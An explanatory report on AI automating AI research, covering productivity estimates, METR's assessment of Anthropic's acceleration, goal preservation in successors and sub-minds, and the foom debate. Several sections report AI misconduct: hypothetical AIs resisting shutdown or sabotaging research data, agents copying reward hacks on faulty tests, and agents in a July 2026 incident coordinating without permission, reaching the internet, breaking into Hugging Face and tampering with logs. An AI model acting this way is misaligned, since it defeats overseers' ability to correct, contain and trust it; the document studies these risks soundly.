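For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a supply of GPUs, and could start subagents. The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But the agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

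The research went wrong early. The agents began with ideas much like the authors', tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found most serious. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not rethink the experiments. This suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, although the reviewer never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

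The study covered only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The fifth run repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models next, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. By November, the companies had surpassed the models described in the results published in August, but OpenAI's researchers were still complaining that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

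How much this weakness matters depends on what most AI research involves. Favaro and Clark argue that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If Favaro and Clark are right, agents that would fail a shadow evaluation could still speed up research a great deal, though people would have to keep choosing its direction.

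### How much more research gets done?

In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was a fourfold gain in their own productivity, the figure used in the growth calculations earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive.

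METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain in one person's work isn't a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

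OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If output is proportional to team size, the headcount answer implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The implied gain is smaller if people partly duplicate each other's work, because losing four of the ten would then reduce output by less than 40%. The question was hypothetical, but the 1.7 estimate is much lower than the figure staff at a different company gave when asked how productive they felt.

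The amount of code can also give a rough estimate of how much agents raise research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that agents at least double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If the new code is wordier or less useful, the gain is smaller. As an illustration of how such a calculation can work, if a 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of a percent, then eight times as much code doubles output, because two is the cube root of eight. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

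A company also has to be able to use the extra work. Anthropic found that code review had become a bottleneck because agents wrote code faster than people could check it, and that its staff had far more new ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff, who worked on it from August 12 to October 29, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

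The main public basis for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score used in the growth calculations. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of this speedup comes from models the public hasn't seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models.

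A faster rise in scores could have causes other than AI's help with research. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute hadn't started growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes account for about 0.2. METR thinks those other causes were probably important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

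A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI systems do the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR lists other reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks with easily checked results, which are also the tasks AI does best. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models became.

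OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. iXBT reports that the best models OpenAI tracked gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index from August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, despite the huge growth in agents' running time. The comparison is imperfect because the two estimates cover overlapping periods and the earlier one may already include some acceleration. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling applies to the whole industry.

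Research can go only twice as fast overall even when agents speed up parts of it much more. Suppose agents make people 12 times as productive at some parts of research and don't help with the rest. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes twice as fast if those parts make up about 55% of the original work. METR's interviews are consistent with this, since staff described AI mainly as an assistant that speeds up research led by people. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

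If the pace stays at twice the old one, AI has given research a large boost without producing self-sustaining acceleration. That would fit Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months, so it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of these limits changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in its current view.

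#### What Anthropic removed

METR had unusual access, including scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

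Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the details that were cut were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave outsiders with only a benchmark trend and the word of an evaluator that has seen more.

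That evaluator, METR, has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August risk report described AI research as significantly faster with AI's help but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, which also read a private version, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

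Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Her judgement relies on METR's own work, so it doesn't independently confirm that work. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised a separate Anthropic analysis of where the company stood against this policy.

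### When might an AI build its successor?

Forecasts of the next steps differ partly because they are about different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A model could do that by following a recipe that people had designed, without coming up with the important ideas itself.

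OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. In September, the company said that by its own measurements it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Later extrapolations give much earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than those already automated, which is doubtful if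 choosing research directions is among the last.

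## Would successors and sub-minds keep the original's goals?

An AI that builds a successor or starts a sub-mind gives power to a mind that it can't fully check and that might pursue different goals. People have the same problem with the AI systems they build, so most of the relevant arguments come from research on controlling AI. Here, saying that a system "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring that thing about.

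### Why an AI would want a better successor

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, including improving themselves and keeping their goals unchanged. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prevent malaria. It has a reason to build a successor that is better at medical research, which could prevent more malaria, but no reason to build a brilliant one that cares only about chess.

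*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case for self-improvement, but warns that an AI might not change itself in ways people would like. The AI would judge each change by the goals it already has, so it could carefully preserve a flaw in those goals.

Even a small chance that a successor's goals will differ adds up over many versions. If each version has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the original goals have about a 90% chance of lasting through ten versions but only about a 37% chance of lasting through a hundred.

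An AI that tried to avoid the risk by editing itself could crash halfway through, because it would be rewriting the code it was running. It would be safer to edit a copy and then start the copy. There would then be two AIs, and one would have to shut down. Writers on self-improving AI call this the *parent-child problem*. The parent has to check that the child works, is better than the parent and has the right goals, and must be able to switch it off if it fails. The child may resist being switched off, or the parent may refuse to shut down even if the child meets all its hopes.

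A bigger improvement makes a successor easier to recognize as better but harder to control. The parent AI could first run the successor in a simulated world, but a clever successor might suspect this and behave well until it got out. An AI with a choice would therefore probably prefer small changes, unless it was in a hurry.

### Why an AI might refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that most AIs capable of building a better successor would have good reasons not to. The usual argument that a much smarter AI would endanger people has three premises: an AI of any ability can have any goal, almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, and it is hard to give an AI exactly the goals one intends. These premises apply just as well when the designer is an AI.

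An AI's ability to copy its own goals may not give it an advantage over human designers. Salib gives the example of an AI whose training rewarded it for each paper clip it made. If it trains a successor with the same kind of reward, the successor will care about the clips it makes itself, and the two will compete for steel. The AI could instead reward both for their combined total, but training can instil a different goal from the one the reward measures, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

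In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys in training, so picking up every key helped it open more chests. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys. In the same way, the paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, and its successor might come to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. To pass on what it really valued, the first AI would have to find those values among billions of weights, and people don't know how to do that either.

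In a discussion of a shorter version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib extended the argument to AIs that edit themselves. If an AI's goals drifted during an edit, the edited AI would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't change them back.

Salib expects AIs to learn first to recognise the danger that a successor might not share their goals, then to build better AIs, and only then to control what those AIs want, because each step seems to require the previous one and more. An AI that had reached the second step but not the third should refuse to go on. So he predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs had their way. An AI that solved the control problem before it could build better AIs wouldn't need to pause. That sounds more dangerous, but it is likely only if the problem is fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

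#### Indifference, orders and rivals

Salib's argument requires an AI that cares about what happens after its current task, but not one that fears death. The malaria AI would accept its own end if its successor prevented more malaria, and would refuse only if it expected the successor to want something else. An AI that wants only to do its current assignment well loses nothing if that assignment is to train the next model. Today's agents behave more like this AI than like the paper-clip AI, although nobody can read their goals to confirm it.

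An AI might also have no choice, because if it refused to work on its successor, the company could retrain it or give the work to another model. That would favour models that comply, so the first AIs to improve themselves might be those that care least about keeping their goals. By late 2026, models that could explain Salib's argument were doing a large share of the work on their successors, and at Anthropic progress was speeding up. This is only weak evidence against the plateau he predicted, because people were still in charge and he was describing AIs that act on goals of their own.

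Such an AI might also pretend to comply. Salib suggests that it could corrupt researchers' data, add faults to their code or produce false results that lead them to dead ends. It would also have a motive that people lack, since companies tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

An AI that refuses to build a successor risks being overtaken by a rival. For example, an AI might think that a successor built now has a 40% chance of sharing its goals, and that waiting for better methods would raise this to 70%. If a rival builds a stronger AI first, the chance that the original AI's goals prevail falls to 5%. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a rival moving first is below about 46%.

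Salib replies that AIs might coordinate better than people. They could show each other their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. The first AIs able to improve themselves would also be few. But Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other side can read goals from it. People would also keep building new AIs that hadn't agreed to anything. His argument is a good reason to expect some AIs to disagree with their makers about successors, but it only weakly suggests that the self-improvement loop would stop.

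### The Löbian obstacle

A proof that the successor will behave well would remove the need for trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this possibility in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an AI built that way would approve of a successor built the same way, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system, T, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It acts only after proving in T that the action is good by the standard of its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The reasoning goes as follows:

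1. The AI reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is good.
2. The AI can't check the successor's actions one by one in advance. If it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be more capable. It needs a conclusion that covers every action the successor might take.
3. To get from "there is a proof in T that the action is good" to "the action is good", the AI needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true.
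4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.
5. The AI can therefore trust the successor's proofs only about actions that it could already prove good itself.

Adding the principle to T as an assumption would make T inconsistent. The principle would apply to every statement, including "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1. T could then prove anything, including that every possible action is good.

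The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ is true." Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves φ. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if L has a proof, φ has one too. Assume that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Together these give "if T proves L, then φ is true", which is L itself. So T proves L and, by the first argument, φ.

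The obstacle applies even to an AI that plans no changes, because such an AI still can't prove in general that its own future proofs will be right. It also extends beyond formal proof to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

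#### Ways around it

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker system. An AI whose system is T plus the assumption that T is consistent can trust a successor that uses T alone. But each generation gives up one such assumption and can prove less than the one before, so an AI that starts with five can produce only five generations of successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. One is an endless chain of systems, each of which accepts the next one's proofs under a condition that it can check for any particular number but can't prove for all numbers. In their example, however, the systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which mathematicians have no reason to believe. In the other construction, each AI accepts its successor's proofs provided that an unknown number, k, is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation.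 The designers can show that k could be as large as they like, but the AI can't find out its value, and it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, offers another partial solution, based on a weaker notion than truth. He also describes a simpler one, in which the second agent is forbidden to act and only helps the first find proofs. For an AI that rewrites itself, the equivalent would be to put some of its code off limits. This is a safeguard, but it removes much of the reason for building a successor.

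Another approach is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. The paper considers agents that maximize expected value. The first agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with an action for every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues assume that the world rewards agents for what they do, not for how they came to do it. Every plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that does the same things without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer changing itself.

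Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one calculation determines every decision and there is no later agent to trust. Their second agent decides separately in each situation, but it may fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it will press red this time too and miss the larger prize. They can prove that this agent also has no reason to modify itself, but only by assuming that it never fails to cooperate with itself in this way, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

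*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system based on rough estimates might be able to trust itself. The system would revise its estimates as it encountered new arguments, and it could revise an estimate after learning that a good argument exists, even before seeing it. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this kind of trust.

Current language models don't wait for a proof before acting, and companies test new models rather than proving them safe, so the Löbian obstacle won't stop AIs from designing their successors. It is a problem for anyone who hoped an AI could be certain about its successors, and the solutions so far either have strange side effects or assume much of what they were meant to show.

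### What training passes on

Without a proof, a successor's goals depend on its training, and training data can pass on traits that no one can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to owls, they trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student in this way.

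Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which 10,000 remained after filtering and thinning. They compared each student with one trained on numbers from a model without the added preference. In the most extreme case, the teacher's instructions expressed a love of Donald Trump. That teacher's student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student.

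A simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing. The effect was strong in the Qwen model, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. A few students became less likely to name the animal their teacher was biased toward.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the shift slightly affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student model trained to imitate those numbers learns the same shift and so comes to favour cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

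Different models represent ideas differently, so the same numbers usually don't produce the same preference in another model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites one exception from Draganov and colleagues, who found that traits could pass between models if the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

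The risk is therefore probably greatest for a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and learns from the predecessor's output. An AI might use this process to pass on its preferences, but it could also pass on a flaw it didn't know it had. The experiments mostly involved simple preferences in small models, so they are weak evidence that a complicated set of goals would survive the same process.

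The mix of training examples can also change goals, as in the drift towards risk-taking in Ngo's story "One". For example, suppose that 10% of the copies are bold, that each bold copy supplies twice as much training data as a cautious one, and that the next generation has the same mix of bold and cautious characters as the data. The bold share rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 64% after four, even though no copy has become bolder or tried to change the system. The AI in the story eventually notices the drift and corrects it, but a real system would need to measure the right trait, and its judgement of how much risk is acceptable might have drifted too.

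### Sub-minds and cancer

Millidge compares a sub-mind that pursues its own goals to a cancer. Cancer begins when mutations let a line of cells multiply without the usual limits. The fastest-growing cells leave the most descendants, although they may kill the body that feeds them. Bodies defend themselves by making damaged cells self-destruct and sending immune cells to attack abnormal ones. A host system would need similar defences, because a sub-mind that gained control of chips or could start copies of itself might also spread and harm the whole system.

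A host system can copy a file exactly, whereas a body's cells make errors when they divide. It can also replace every sub-mind with a fresh copy of a version it trusts. But sub-minds with identical weights may still have different goals. Salib points out that training usually rewards an AI for what that AI does. If it has learned to maximise its own output, each copy will try to maximise a different quantity, the output of that copy, and may compete with the others for resources.

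Bad behaviour can also spread faster among sub-minds than among cells. A cancer cell passes its mutations only to its descendants, but a sub-mind can learn bad behaviour by reading another sub-mind's work.

#### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

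In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. In most versions, an automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used most. The figures come from several experiments with slightly different conditions.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
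|---|---:|
| No team | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
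| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

The weights were the same in every row. A host system that knew how often the model cheats alone would still know very little about how often it cheats in a team.

Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, since they copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. Agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that can't be passed without cheating, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after it was rejected. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who read the rejected code still copied it. A host system might do better to delete such code from the record than to label it, although Vaid didn't test this.

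Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

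However, one bad agent wasn't the only source of the cheating. In the first of those rounds, at most six agents in each network could have seen the planted cheat, but the 11% that cheated amounts to about 21 agents. Seeing honest teammates fail may be another cause. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had seen no cheating. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks copied the cheat, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

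The results also varied by model. Every OpenAI model in the tests cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found the opposite ranking among earlier models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its record had been empty. Ending a sub-mind after each task, as happens with Hanson's spurs, may therefore prevent most of a bad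 habit from carrying over.

But this works only if the host doesn't train on what the sub-mind produced. A host that improves itself by distilling its teams' accepted work could make a temporary habit last. Vaid's models had fixed weights, so the experiments didn't test this. They also covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents supposed to work in isolation had coordinated with one another without permission.

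### Checking weaker and stronger minds

A system that designed its own sub-minds would have options that Vaid's agents didn't. It could give a sub-mind only the abilities its task requires, test the same saved copy of it under thousands of conditions, and control what it reads from other sub-minds. It might also inspect a sub-mind's internal activity. Blank and colleagues' work is mildly encouraging about inspection, because the trait they studied left a clear trace inside the model even though the training data looked harmless. However, they already knew which trait to look for, and a host searching for unknown goals wouldn't have that advantage.

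Most of these checks are easier if the sub-mind is weaker than the host, and a host can often make it weaker. But a successor is useful only if it is more capable than the host, so it might recognise a test or find a way of cheating that no earlier system would notice. Vaid's reviewer ran the same model as the agents it judged and looked for a kind of cheating that people already understood, so its near-perfect record doesn't show that it could judge a smarter model.

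Anthropic's weak-to-strong project dealt with something closer to this problem, but the agents' best method didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size. An AI that used such a method on its successor would have to know whether the method still worked on a model larger than any it had tried.

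## Would one system pull ahead, and what would be at risk?

Fast AI progress could happen inside one system that leaves the rest of the world behind, usually nicknamed "foom", or across many systems whose owners trade with and copy each other. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion in 2011 was that the first to have an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

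### UberTool and the protected level

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their posts, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools. It uses each improvement to produce the next and keeps the best tools to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson then points out that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help to improve each other. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving tools, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

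Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* about tractors, which have so many parts that even a spectacular improvement to one part usually makes the whole tractor only slightly better.

Hanson also wrote that a winner's lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can see and copy what the winner did. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. He attributed the more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

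Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would break with this history. Evolution produced cats and people, but they hardly changed how evolution works. People invented writing and science, but scientists still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In each case, something that stays the same produces things that keep getting better. Yudkowsky called the unchanging part a protected level. A self-improving AI would have no such level, because it would also redesign itself. He thought this kind of feedback helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't.

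Hanson replied that a system able to rewrite itself isn't necessarily wise enough to do it well. He also argued that farming and industry each raised growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, though neither changed the brain.

By late 2026, the race between AI companies looked more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Much of the progress also came from small improvements, as Hanson would have expected.

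Other developments fit Yudkowsky's view better. Each leading company trains a large general model instead of assembling one from parts that others sell. Agents now edit training code and help design chips, so less of the process is protected, although people still supply most of the main ideas. Companies also have good reasons to stop leaks, which is partly why Anthropic cut so much from METR's assessment.

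The original scenario's assumption of a small team looks dated. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson's 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defined a local explosion as one in which a small team with tiny resources overtakes the rest of the world combined within hours to months. The leading developers are no longer small. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so it would start closer to overtaking the rest of the world than the team Hanson described.

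The close race is good evidence that no competitor pulls far ahead while people lead the research. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once the self-improvement loop sustained itself, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

### How six months can become a large lead

The value of a lead in time depends on how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles during it. Suppose two developers with equal resources follow the same path six months apart, and efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The leader stays about 2.5 times as efficient as its rival, however long the race goes on.

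The result is very different if growth speeds up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would happen after full automation if published estimates of the returns to research are right and nothing else limits progress. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The table applies these figures to a leader and a rival that automates its research six months later, from the same starting level.

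| Months since the leader automated | Leader's gain in efficiency | Rival's gain | Leader's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | none yet | 2.6-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 2.6-fold | 5-fold |
| 15 | 58-fold | 5.2-fold | 11-fold |
| 17 | 400-fold | 9.3-fold | 43-fold |
| 18 | 3,400-fold | 13-fold | 260-fold |

The rival is six months behind in every row. For the first year, the leader's advantage grows slowly enough that a rival with five times as many chips could make up for it. By month 17, five times as many chips would be far from enough.

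Hanson's definition requires the leader to outdo everyone else combined. If the leader owned a tenth of the world's AI chips and everyone else followed the same path as the rival, the leader would need more than a ninefold advantage per chip. It would reach that between months 12 and 15.

The last rows are the least believable. By month 17 a doubling takes less than two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If leaks let the rival copy each discovery two months after the leader made it, the leader's advantage at month 17 would be about sevenfold instead of 43-fold. If software reached its limit at a 58-fold gain, the leader would get there in month 15 and the rival in month 21, so an elevenfold advantage would disappear within half a year. How much that advantage mattered would depend on what the leader did in the meantime.

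This gap comes from systems redesigning their successors. Running more sub-minds gives a developer an advantage only in proportion to its chips, because anyone with an equally good model can run copies of it too.

### Risks that come from speed

Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies in the race. The group accepts that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but argues that it would also make several dangers worse.

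One risk is that people would have less time to correct mistakes. Suppose researchers need six months to discover that a model has learned the wrong goal and to find a remedy. If AI development were ten times faster than it is today, their company would by then have made five years' progress at today's pace, and several successors may have inherited the flaw. AI could also speed up the search for flaws, but only if people can trust the AI doing the search.

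The same problem affects defences outside the company. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Oversight could also fall behind the work it is supposed to check. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement that AI did 1% of the company's research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms. They also estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if an expert-level model costs no more to run than today's models. The estimate assumes that OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day and that models use about 500,000 tokens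 on research tasks that would take a person a day.

Even at the lowest figure, AI researchers would produce more work than people could review. If 2,000 people each checked the daily work of ten AI researchers, they would see 1% of what 2 million produced. Other AI systems would have to check the rest, and people might gradually lose the skills to judge whether those systems were checking it properly. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could use the lack of oversight to "poison" its successors. Britain's AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

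An incident in July 2026 showed that containment can fail without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to cybersecurity tests, which they were supposed to work on in isolation from one another. But agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

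Concentration of power is the danger that depends most on one system pulling ahead. Courts, elections, competitors and foreign governments can restrain a powerful organisation only while it can't vastly out-think and out-act all of them. In his 2017 post, Hanson likewise argued that law, competition and social norms keep today's firms and nations mostly under control but might fail if one small system suddenly became stronger than everyone else.

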